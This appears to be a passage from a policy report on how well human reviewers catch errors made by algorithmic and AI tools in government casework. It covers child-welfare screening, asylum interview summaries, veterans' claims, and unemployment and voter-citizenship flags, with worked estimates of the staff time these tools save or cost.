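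Some of those investigations were probably justified. A family with a correct score of 17 could still need a visit, and screeners investigated about 45% of all reports. The recalculated score is also just a model's estimate of risk, so a screener who disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Even when the displayed removal-risk score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated high-risk families about as often as when the score was correct.

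The results of the investigations support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with scores in the same range, more than half of those whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. This comparison does not show what happened to families the screeners turned away, but it suggests that the screeners had noticed real problems.

Inflated scores made a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where screeners were less likely to investigate families whose scores were too high. The screeners were better at avoiding omission errors than commission errors. This is less encouraging for benefit agencies, whose reviewers mainly have to spot the tool's false alarms.

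Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, by contrast, when human mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges in Maryland tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Reviewers in different jobs may therefore be good at catching different kinds of mistake.

The Allegheny screeners took the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports with a high recalculated risk, up from 58%. The overall share of reports they investigated hardly changed, probably because the county had only so many investigators. The share of investigations that led to no services and no link to an open case fell from 63% to 56%. The tool seems to have helped the county choose better cases for the same number of investigations, although this comparison of two periods cannot rule out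 other causes.

### Why the screeners did better

The screeners had information that the tool lacked or had misread. They heard the call and could look up the family's original records, including the entries that the software had turned into zeros. Green and Chen's participants had only the facts used to calculate the score, so they had little basis for correcting it when they disagreed.

ACC's case managers would read the same medical notes and scans that HICO processes, so a mistake in the file could mislead both. A case manager can also phone the client or the doctor, but if the 72-hour limit leaves no time for a call, the review will catch only mistakes that are visible in the file.

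Experience probably also helped the Allegheny screeners, who had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data. An agency's reviewers could therefore be effective in a tool's first year and less effective later, as experienced staff leave.

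Whether a reviewer notices an error also depends on its type. A screener can see that a family with a long history of investigations has an oddly low score. But if a model gives slightly too much weight to a common characteristic, no single file will look strange. The Allegheny results provide little evidence about errors of that kind.

Skitka's students followed a faulty aid even though they had perfectly reliable instruments, so information alone was not enough to prevent their errors. They were beginners, and their aid gave them instructions, whereas the county's tool gave a number that screeners weighed against other considerations. These studies cannot show which difference mattered most, because the researchers did not vary them one at a time.

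The Allegheny tool gave screeners no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the values behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records, which would have made them more likely to miss high-risk families.

### What an override rate can tell an agency

Agencies and regulators often look at how frequently reviewers disagree with a tool. According to Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, some official guidance warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. The override rate is easy to calculate, but it depends on the tool as well as the reviewers:

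Override rate = (hit rate × share of right flags rejected) + ((1 − hit rate) × share of false flags rejected)

The table shows three invented offices that each review 1,000 flags and have the same override rate.

| Hit rate | Right flags rejected | False flags rejected | Override rate | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 400 |

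Three offices could each override one flag in ten, and nobody could tell them apart from that rate alone. The first has a good tool and reviewers who make no mistakes. In the second, the reviewers' choices are no better than random. The third has a poor tool, and its reviewers accept most of the false flags.

A high rejection rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. From 2011, Kentucky required courts to use risk assessments when deciding on release before trial. According to research cited by Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without a money payment for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back. Judges therefore rejected at least 61% of these recommendations. They were clearly not approving the tool's recommendations automatically, but this does not show that their decisions were better.

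In ACC's trial of HICO, clinical advisors recommended suspension in only 23.5% of reviews, so they cannot have been approving every flag automatically. That rate is not evidence that their recommendations to suspend were correct. A high override rate is normal for a tool that selects cases for review, because most of its flags are false.

An agency with a reliable estimate of the hit rate can calculate the minimum number of false flags its reviewers must have accepted. In the example with 11,800 flags, 2,100 were right. If reviewers had overridden half of the flags, they would have accepted the other 5,900, of which at least 3,800 were false. Perfect reviewers would have overridden 82%, so even an override rate of 50%, which may look like evidence of independent judgement, would be too low.

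A more direct test is to mix cases with known answers into the normal queue and compare how often reviewers reject correct and false flags. Good reviewers reject far more of the false ones. If they reject both at similar rates, the review adds little, whatever the overall override rate. The Allegheny fault created a rough version of this test by accident. Screeners chose not to investigate 43% of the reports that were labelled wrongly and 29% of those labelled correctly, a real but modest difference.

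The test needs a fair number of cases. If reviewers rejected 40 out of 50 false flags, the agency could conclude only that their long-run rejection rate was between about 67% and 89%. The agency could also give the same files, without the flags, to a second group of reviewers and compare the two groups' decisions to measure how much the flag influenced them.

Someone has to establish the right answers first, and a second AI model may not be good enough. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. It tested eight set-ups of the model and compared their labels with those of human coders. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but the human coders gave another. If the human coders were right, these shared mistakes made up more than half of the standard set-up's errors, and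 an agency that relied on agreement between the set-ups would have missed all of them.

Yorke also calculated how many labels would go to a human reviewer if a rule selected every label with a score below 0.99. The score was meant to reflect the model's confidence. The rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of labels depending on the set-up, although the set-ups were about equally accurate. At the lowest rate, a reviewer would see about 11 of the 1,200 labels, and correcting every mistake among them would still leave at least 345 errors. No reviewers took part, and some of the variation in the share selected came from how Yorke extracted the scores. But the calculation shows that an agency could have excellent reviewers and a reassuring override rate while most errors never reached them.

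### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, co-author of the risk-score experiments, argues that people generally cannot do what governments ask of reviewers. He examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others require that a person be able to use discretion and make the final decision. The strictest demand "meaningful" human oversight, but none of these defines what makes it meaningful.

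Green considers the first approach easy to evade, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. The second assumes that people will use their discretion well. He cites research on police in London, who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Some also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

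Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually require that reviewers be free to override the tool, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without relying on the tool too much. Green argues that people who are free to override a tool often do so badly, that explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists even after training and instructions to check.

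He concludes from this that if reviewers cannot catch the errors, a promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe, and frontline staff take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. An agency's leaders choose the tool, the threshold and the number of reviewers, but the official who approved a wrong flag is easier to identify.

The Allegheny study is the main difficulty for Green's argument. He mentions it as an exception to the "vast majority" of research, but much of that research tests laypeople making predictions from a few facts, so the number of studies is less persuasive than it sounds. The Allegheny screeners were trained officials making real decisions, and they compensated for many of the tool's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should keep people who can contradict the tool and design the work to help them do it.

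The evidence on judges can also be read in more than one way. A judge who detains a defendant against the tool's recommendation may know something that is not in the tool's data, or may put more weight on public safety, so disagreeing with the score is not in itself an error. Green's point about race is harder to dismiss, because treating people with the same score differently needs a justification.

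Green is probably too pessimistic about what reviewers can do, but the Allegheny study doesn't justify optimism either. Screeners still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled reports, even though they had good information and experience. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt a tool. This makes sense even if some reviewers do well, because an agency cannot know in advance whether its staff will perform like the Allegheny screeners or like Skitka's students.

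ACC has not published a test of whether its staff rely too heavily on HICO. DWP's blind review of advances avoids part of the problem, because caseworkers cannot defer to a flag they don't know about. They may still assume that every request in their queue is suspicious.

### The time saved by agreeing

Green also criticises *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling, for giving judges contradictory instructions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it never changes a decision. The same contradiction affects review time. Reviewers provide the most independent check when they examine every file as if the tool did not exist, but the tool then saves no time on that review. If they save time by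 trusting the tool, they give up some of that independence.

In the earlier example with 11,800 flags, spending five minutes on each flag instead of 90 would cut review time by 94%, from 17,700 hours to 983. Suppose that careful reviewers reject 95% of the 9,700 false flags and hurried ones reject only 20%. Hurrying would then raise the number of sound claims wrongly acted on from 485 to 7,760.

The agency may have to use some of the saved time to correct these mistakes. If all 7,275 additional people challenged the decision, quick review would still save staff time unless each correction took more than about 2.3 hours. If only one in five did, each correction could take up to 11.5 hours before the saving disappeared. In that case, the agency's timesheets could show a saving even though the other 5,820 people had been wrongly treated and never challenged the decision.

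## Staff time measured in government deployments

To find out whether a tool saves time, an agency has to time the same work with and without it, including the time staff spend checking and correcting the output. Few agencies publish such measurements. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, made some of them when it tried out two AI tools for asylum cases. Both tools produce text that an official is supposed to check before relying on it, though neither flags cases.

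### Two pilots in asylum casework

Asylum decision-makers read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, and look up the government's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office piloted an AI tool for each task separately in 2024 and reported the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One tool uses a large language model to summarise the transcript. The other answers typed questions by finding and summarising passages in the country notes. In each pilot, decision-makers with the tool and a comparison group without it logged information about their own cases.

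| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Surveyed users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

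The 23 minutes saved was 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Users of the search tool saved roughly 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The Home Office did not publish the total time spent on country research, so the search tool's saving can't be given as a percentage.

These figures are better than most claims about time saved because they use comparison groups. *Asylum*, a Home Office written answer to Parliament, says the Cabinet Office reviewed and agreed the methods. But staff reported their own times and knew whether they had the tool. The department chose offices that were available and did not report assigning staff or cases at random. The comparison group for summaries had only 15 members. If one of them had taken two hours longer over each transcript than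 the others, that could have raised the group's average by eight minutes, about a third of the reported saving.

The logs do not show that staff used the time they saved to handle more cases. In the summary pilot, both groups logged about 0.4 cases per person per week. At that rate, saving 23 minutes per case frees about nine minutes a week, too little to noticeably change the number of cases. Decision-makers may have saved more time than this if they logged only part of their work. In the search pilot, people with the tool logged 5.4 cases each and people without it logged 7.1. The groups may have differed in experience, working hours or how diligently they kept the log, so these figures do not establish that the tool slowed anyone down. However, the Home Office cannot use the pilot to promise more decisions.

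### The checking that the 23 minutes leaves out

In the summary pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not say how long these checks took or subtract that time from the saving.

Out of every 100 summaries, 91 reached a decision-maker and saved 23 minutes each, or about 35 hours in total. Specialists would have used up those 35 hours if they had spent more than 21 minutes checking each of the 100 summaries. To find information missing from a summary, a specialist would have to read the transcript, and decision-makers without the tool took about 72 minutes to do that. At that speed, checking 100 summaries would take 120 hours.

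An agency can reasonably treat this checking as needed only for the trial and stop checking every summary once the tool is in normal use. But decision-makers then receive the faulty summaries that specialists would have removed. The pilot measured the time people save with summaries that someone else has already checked, and the saving with unchecked ones could be quite different.

The same problem affects the finding on quality. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions, judged them about equally good in both groups, and attributed none of the faults they found to the tool. The Home Office did not give the sample size. Even a large sample could not have shown how faulty summaries affect decisions, because the specialists had removed the summaries they recognised as faulty.

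Some decision-makers said in interviews that they had saved very little time, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple, so a decision-maker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. Of the 26 users who answered the survey, only 42% thought the summary contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it.

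### Why search results are easier to check

The search tool saved more time per case, probably in part because finding a passage takes much longer than confirming it. A decision-maker may have to look through several long country notes to find two relevant paragraphs, but reading them takes only a few minutes once the tool has supplied a reference. The Home Office designed the tool so that users had to open the full note, so the 37-minute saving should already account for most of the time spent checking.

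Users said that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. For the rest, they presumably had to ask again or search by hand, and the logged time should include that work. Decision-makers can easily check the passages the tool cites, but the references don't help them spot relevant passages it left out. If they miss such a passage too, the logged time would not include the consequences.

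Oddly, the tool that saved more time was less popular. The gap between 54% and 65% could easily be chance, since one survey had 39 replies and the other 26. But savings may also vary widely between users around the average of 37 minutes. The Home Office notes that new decision-makers find country research especially slow, while some respondents saw no advantage over searching the notes directly. If new staff save an hour and experienced staff save ten minutes, the tool's benefit will depend on staff turnover.

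The two results can't simply be added together to give a saving of an hour per case, because the pilots took place in different offices and neither group used both tools. A decision-maker who already has a summary may ask the search tool better questions, or may spend longer reconciling the two tools' outputs.

### Interview summaries in daily use

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and began using the summary tool on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister responsible told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, added that quality checkers regularly examine interviews and decisions, including whether the decision-maker considered every document. The department also had expert testing and an error-reporting inbox for the search tool, and was setting up the same arrangements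 for summaries.

Campaigners consider this inadequate. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from SOAS University of London and the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out that no rule makes caseworkers compare the AI's text with the original. An inbox also collects only the errors that somebody notices and takes the time to report.

The minister and his critics could both be right, since someone can read a whole transcript without comparing it line by line with a summary. But if decision-makers do read everything, the 23-minute saving is harder to explain. Most likely, the summary spares them from rereading the transcript. Pilot users described the summary as a refresher, and someone returning to a case after some weeks might otherwise have read the transcript again. Larger savings are possible if people skip the first reading, but then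 they are not following the procedure the minister described. The Home Office could check by recording how long decision-makers have the transcript open.

Results from the first months suggest that the summaries have become less reliable. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article that credits Open Rights Group with obtaining the documents, reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. That is 22%, compared with 9% in the pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, also reports higher error rates than in the pilot. It says that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

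If the department chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. The rate could also have risen because the specialists applied a stricter standard than in the pilot, or looked first at the kinds of case they expected to cause trouble. The department has not published the form they used to mark the summaries, so outsiders cannot tell whether a "failure" means a missing date or a missing account of torture.

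If those 203 checks are the same ones that made up the 0.3%, the tool produced between 58,000 and 81,000 summaries in about three months. At a 22% failure rate, at least 12,000 of them would be faulty, and nearly all of those would have gone to decision-makers without an expert check. The total number of summaries looks high for such a short period, so the 203 and the 0.3% may cover different dates or count summaries differently.

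The Home Office says that trained specialists make the decisions, that it regularly evaluates the tools, and that it plans to publish updated results, according to *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a UA.News summary of a Guardian report. The department's 2025 evaluation recommended a full evaluation after deployment. To find out whether the tool saves time, the department would have to measure how long people take when they use unchecked summaries, including the time they spend correcting errors.

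Asylum casework was already changing before April 2026, so comparing speed before and after that date would not be enough. An inspection by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, covering June to December 2025, found that the quality of decisions had fallen to an "unacceptable level", according to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN). Inspectors linked this to a strong focus on productivity. The summary tool cannot have caused the decline, since it was not yet in general use. The search tool was in use for most of the period, but so were other measures to speed up decisions, including time targets.

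Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* gives another reason not to count the 23 minutes as a pure saving. The group argues that writing their own summary also helps officials put their thoughts in order, which makes them more confident in the decision. It offers no measurements, and some of the reading that the tool replaces is surely routine. But officials who don't write the summary may need the time later, when they write the reasons for a refusal.

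### Summaries of barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the UK's lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, requires stricter checking. Employers and others send it referrals about people who may pose a risk. Since October 2026, its entry in the government's register of algorithms has described a tool that summarises the evidence in each referral. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the entry at length.

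The tool attaches a summary, with a citation for every point, to each case that arrives through the online portal. A team of about 16 people receives about 1,200 cases a month and uses the tool for triage, the first look at a case. The DBS says team members "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before". Its listed safeguards include mandatory review of the source material, training, and quality checks on a sample of cases.

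If staff do review the evidence as before, the summary is one more document to read. Spending five minutes on each summary would add 100 hours a month across the team. Staff could still save time overall if the summary helps them navigate a long file or tells them which documents to read first. Each caseworker handles 75 cases a month, so triage can take no more than about two hours per case on average. The tool would have to save eight minutes per case, after subtracting the time spent reading the summary, to free the equivalent of one of the 16 caseworkers.

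None of the extracts Illingworth quotes reports a time saving, and he found no published accuracy figure. The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, then on about 140 real cases. Even if all 140 summaries had been faultless, the true failure rate could still have been about 2%, or 25 cases a month.

The citations overcome the main complaint about the Home Office's pilot summaries, because a caseworker can go straight to the source of a doubtful statement. Illingworth is concerned about omissions. The tool selects passages from the referral, summarises them, and then runs automated checks on whether the summary follows from those passages. If it misses an important page when selecting passages, the summary can still pass every check and every citation can be correct. The caseworker would discover the gap only by reading the file. Illingworth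 gives no example of this happening, but the risk explains why the DBS cannot easily drop the full review without reducing safety.

### Veterans' claims in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is using AI on a backlog of disability claims, with fewer people to check the results. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, officials and lawmakers disagreed about whether the tools help, and neither side offered timings, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

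The VA had 600,000 pending claims. Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said it had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said the tools often produce incorrect information and slow examiners down, leaving some feeling more like an "unpaid software tester". Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, attributes the reports of incorrect information to VA employees who had spoken about the tools.

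Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, said AI could help it make "faster and better decisions" and that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The second point is about responsibility and does not answer Budzinski's complaint, because the examiners who decide the claims also have to correct the AI's output.

Budzinski's evidence is second-hand, and she had a political reason to stress the effect of the staff cuts. Her account is still plausible, particularly because she said the department punishes employees who miss production standards. If those standards count finished claims but give no credit for fixing the software's mistakes, the time lost to a bad tool will appear in the records as slow work by examiners. The department could test this by having examiners work on similar claims with and without the tools and recording the time they spend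 on corrections.

At 1,800 hours a year each, the 2,700 full-time examiners lost would have worked about 4.9 million hours a year. A tool that saved 23 minutes per claim, as the Home Office reported for its summaries, would have to be used on 12.7 million claims a year to make up for those hours, which is 21 times the number of claims that were pending.

Quicker reading would also do little for most of the backlog. About 80% of the pending claims, or 480,000, were still in the evidence-gathering stage, so many were presumably waiting for medical records. Witnesses at the hearing expected a new electronic health record system to help because it makes those records easier to transfer. That could shorten a veteran's wait considerably without changing how long an examiner spends on the file.

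In an April 2026 report, the VA's inspector general identified 8,000 automated decisions or letters from the Pension and Fiduciary Service that left out favourable findings and had incomplete summaries of the evidence. The service handles pensions and payments to people who cannot manage their own money, so the figure does not measure errors in disability claims. "Automated" may also refer to templates and fixed rules instead of AI.

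These errors do not necessarily mean that the automation wasted staff time. Suppose that correcting each of the 8,000 documents took 30 minutes, or 4,000 hours in all. If the software saved ten minutes of drafting on each document, it would recover those hours after 24,000 documents. Without knowing how many documents it produced, one cannot tell whether the department saved time overall. The calculation also assumes that staff correct the documents. If they don't, the department spends no time on corrections, but a veteran who wants to challenge a decision may not know which facts the department has already accepted.

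Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the hearing that the VA had made real improvements to its claims technology but had not consistently met its goals. He was more optimistic about a model that detects fraudulent changes to the bank details used for veterans' payments. Like other tools that select cases for review, it probably adds to staff's work.

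### Shorter reviews at the nuclear regulator

One of the largest claims of time saved is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of its own performance. Basia Sall, its chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening licensing reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) gives the saving as months in its headline.

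AI could plausibly help more here than in a benefits office, because licensing reviews involve long technical documents and much of the work is finding earlier decisions or checking one part of an application against another. If a search that took an engineer a week now takes an hour, the engineer can spend a day verifying the result and still save most of the week. An official who handles several short cases a day has far less time to save on each one, and so less time to spend checking the result.

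But months measure calendar time. A review can finish earlier because more people work on it, the applicant answers questions faster, or managers move it ahead of other applications. To show that AI reduced the work, the commission would have to compare staff hours on similar applications before and after it introduced the tools, including the hours its engineers spent verifying the output.

### What makes the difference

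A tool is most likely to save time when it removes a step that staff used to carry out. ACC's system for accepting simple injury claims does this, and so does software that drafts a pension letter. The Home Office and the DBS say their summaries replace no part of the decision process, so the summaries can save time only by helping staff do the same steps faster.

When a person still checks the output, the time saved depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the task. References are quick to check, but checking a summary for omissions takes about as long as reading the document, so summaries save time largely because people don't check fully for omissions.

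The remaining factor is how often staff have to redo the work. The Home Office figures are enough for a rough version of the break-even calculation. It assumes that each sound summary saves 23 minutes, while each faulty one saves nothing and adds work, either immediately or later. The last column shows how much extra time a faulty summary could add on average before the tool saved no time overall.

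| Faulty summaries | Extra checking per summary | Break-even cost of a faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| 9%, as in the pilot | None | 3 hours 53 minutes |
| 9% | 10 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| 22%, as in the later checks | None | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| 22% | 10 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 22% | 20 minutes | No saving even if errors cost nothing |

At the pilot's failure rate, the tool would save time unless errors took very long to correct. At the later rate, a ten-minute check of each summary leaves so little time saved that one follow-up interview could cancel the savings from several sound summaries. Alsherif and Deen identify the model behind both asylum tools as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes, which could restore the savings, but the Home Office would need specialists to read another few hundred transcripts to measure the new failure rate.

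## Work passed to claimants, appeals bodies and other offices

The team that reviews flags often does only part of the work they create. Claimants look for documents, tribunals hear appeals and other offices correct records, but the reviewers' timesheets include none of this. To find out whether a tool saves staff time overall, an agency has to count the hours in every office involved:

Staff hours saved = old work that stops − review − rework − appeals − running the tool

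### A worked example

In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, a tool produces 11,800 flags, of which 9,700 are false. Suppose that reviewers uphold 5% of the false flags, or 485, and that 60% of the affected claimants (291) appeal and win. Each appeal takes 12 staff hours, and restoring the claim takes another two. One analyst works full time on the tool.

| Entry | Calculation | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
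| Old work that stops | 5,000 random reviews × 1.5 hours | +7,500 |
| Review | 11,800 flags × 1.5 hours | −17,700 |
| Appeals | 291 × 12 hours | −3,492 |
| Rework | 291 × 2 hours | −582 |
| Running the tool | One analyst for a year | −1,800 |
| Total | | −16,074 |

Appeals add a fifth to the review hours, even though reviewers correctly rejected 95% of the false flags. If a tribunal does eight of the 12 hours on each appeal, the agency will record only 1,164 hours of appeals work, and the tribunal will need staff for the other 2,328 hours. The extra hours may still be worthwhile, since the tool finds up to 2,100 errors, while the random reviews found about 150.

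Claimants' time needs a separate total, because the agency doesn't pay for it. If each of the 11,800 flagged people spends three hours finding documents and answering questions, the total is 35,400 hours, twice what the reviewers spend. People whose claims were sound spend 29,100 of those hours. Some also lose income while they wait.

An agency can reduce its own hours by shifting work to claimants. For example, if it made claimants sort and label their documents before sending them in, reviewers might save 15 minutes per case while each claimant spent an extra hour. Over 11,800 cases, the agency would save 2,950 hours and claimants would spend 11,800 more.

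### California's suspended claims

California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, shifted work to claimants. In December 2020 it hired a consultant to screen nearly 10 million claims from the pandemic for fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped payment on them without warning. People had to prove their identity through a new verification service to get their money. EDD eventually confirmed 600,000 of the claims as legitimate, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). Those people went without payment for several weeks.

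The California Senate Republican Caucus (2024), which opposed the state's Democratic administration, says in a timeline that EDD suspended the claims without reviewing them, and calls the screening tool an algorithm. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, says only that the consultant looked for potentially fraudulent characteristics, so the tool could have used fixed rules or machine learning.

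If each of the 600,000 legitimate claimants spent two hours proving their identity, they spent 1.2 million hours in total, about a year's work for 670 full-time employees. EDD would have needed a large team to make the same checks itself. EDD also withheld about $198 million from these claimants for each week of the suspension, based on the state's usual average benefit of $330 a week.

Many of them waited longer than a few weeks. About 409,000 people had verified their identity by 18 February 2021, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. If the two counts cover the same group, roughly 190,000 legitimate claimants passed the check after that date, at least six weeks after EDD stopped their payments.

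The other 500,000 claims were not necessarily fraudulent. In February, about 454,000 people had never opened the email asking them to verify their identity, and 71,000 had given up or failed the check. A fraudster would probably ignore such an email, but so might someone who had already used up their benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office criticises EDD for counting claims as fraudulent when workers did not confirm their identity. On that basis EDD estimated $1.3 billion of fraud in the regular state programme, but the Office thinks the true amount may have been as little as $100 million. At most about 45% of the flagged claims were therefore fraudulent, and the share could have been much lower.

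### Michigan's reversed fraud findings

Michigan later re-examined the fraud findings that its MiDAS system had helped produce between October 2013 and August 2015. The computer had made some of these findings alone and had referred other cases to an investigator. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the two groups.

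| How the agency had decided the case | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency made far fewer mistakes when a person was involved, although the computer may have referred a different kind of case to investigators. Even so, the agency reversed nearly half of the fraud findings that involved an investigator. Counting findings made with and without an investigator, it reversed about 44,100, or 70%. The often-quoted 93% figure comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the agency cleared people of fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

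In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive the agency. In others, the agency had misread employers' quarterly wage reports. Someone who earned all of a quarter's wages in January and claimed benefits in March could seem to have been working while claiming. MiDAS may have been reasonably good at finding overpayments, but fraud requires intent, which wage records cannot establish.

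MiDAS may not have used machine learning, although Martin and colleagues describe it as AI-driven. Comparing claims with wage records does not require machine learning, and the news site Michigan Capitol Confidential refers to the system's "rules".

Only about 7% of the fraud findings reached an appeal. The agency resolved 4,955 cases from the period through appeals, and nobody had appealed the 62,784 cases it re-examined. One reason was that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to a state auditor's finding reported in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

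An agency that counted only appeals would have missed all 44,100 wrong findings in the re-examined cases, about nine for every case resolved on appeal. In the invented example, lowering the appeal rate from 60% to 7% would cut appeals from 291 to 34 and the hours spent on them from 3,492 to about 410. The agency would appear to have saved about 3,100 more hours because 257 more people had accepted a wrong decision.

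If staff spent an hour on each of the 62,784 cases, re-examining the findings took about a year's work from 35 full-time employees. The agency also had to refund more than $20.8 million, and the state settled for another $20 million in 2024. Refunds understate how many people the mistakes affected. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it owed a refund in only 13% of reversed cases, and that in the others it had often never collected the penalty.

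Some of the refunds came from a fund for penalties and interest, which had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. Anyone who counted those penalties as savings from the tool would have had to subtract the refunds later. The agency also took back the work it had automated, and from August 2015 trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, a spokesman told Michigan Public (2016).

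### Citizenship checks and county election offices

Several American states have used a federal tool called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) to look for non-citizens among registered voters. SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in Social Security data and, if this does not show that the person is a citizen, searches other federal databases. The Texas Tribune (2026), in a joint investigation with ProPublica, reported that the Social Security data is often out of date for people who were born abroad and became citizens after receiving their Social Security number.

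Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE in 2025 and received 2,724 flags, about one for every 6,600 voters. Officials could not have checked the whole list by hand, so the tool made the search possible. In October the state sent the flags to the counties. County officials were to investigate and, if they could not confirm a voter's citizenship, ask the voter for proof. Voters who did not reply within 30 days could lose their registration.

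Texas could have checked the flags first against records at its own driver's licence agency, which keeps copies of people's passports and birth certificates. The state did not request this check until 4 May 2026, and the agency finished it on 16 June, according to The Texas Tribune. In the meantime, county staff tried to get the same information themselves. When Travis County's voter registrar asked the state for help, the secretary of state's office referred her to the licence agency, which said state law barred it from helping her directly.

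By September 2026, Texas had confirmed that 578 of the flagged voters, or 21%, were citizens. SAVE had flagged 506 of them because it did not yet have their passport information, according to KERA News' *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026). Texas could have avoided most of its known false flags by waiting for the federal government to add this data. The state referred another 117 people for investigation of possible illegal voting. These figures do not cover the outcomes of the remaining flags, about 2,000.

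The state flagged 84 voters in Denton County, and 12 of them proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had correctly stated on their forms that they were not citizens, but county staff had registered them by mistake. The county cancelled the other 58 registrations, more than two-thirds of the total, because the voters had not replied by the deadline or the letters had come back (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Some of those 58 people may have been citizens.

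Counties treated the same kind of flag very differently. Hidalgo cancelled 148 of its 149 flagged registrations, while El Paso kept all 165 voters it was reviewing, according to La Nación's *Ciudadanía americana y nuevas reglas para votar en Texas*, which cites the broadcaster Telemundo. In Fort Bend County, nine citizens were off the voter roll during the March primary.

Before it had checked the flags, Missouri told county clerks to stop flagged voters from voting. About 70 clerks objected in a letter to the speaker of the state House. After the federal government corrected its data, the list for St. Louis County shrank from 691 people to 133.

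Officials who passed on the flags tended to see checking them as someone else's job. The federal official in charge of SAVE said it was up to the states to decide what to do with the results. A spokesperson for the Texas secretary of state said her office had not reviewed them because it was not an investigative agency. County clerks then had to check the flags. Some did not know how to investigate a voter's citizenship and simply wrote to the voter.

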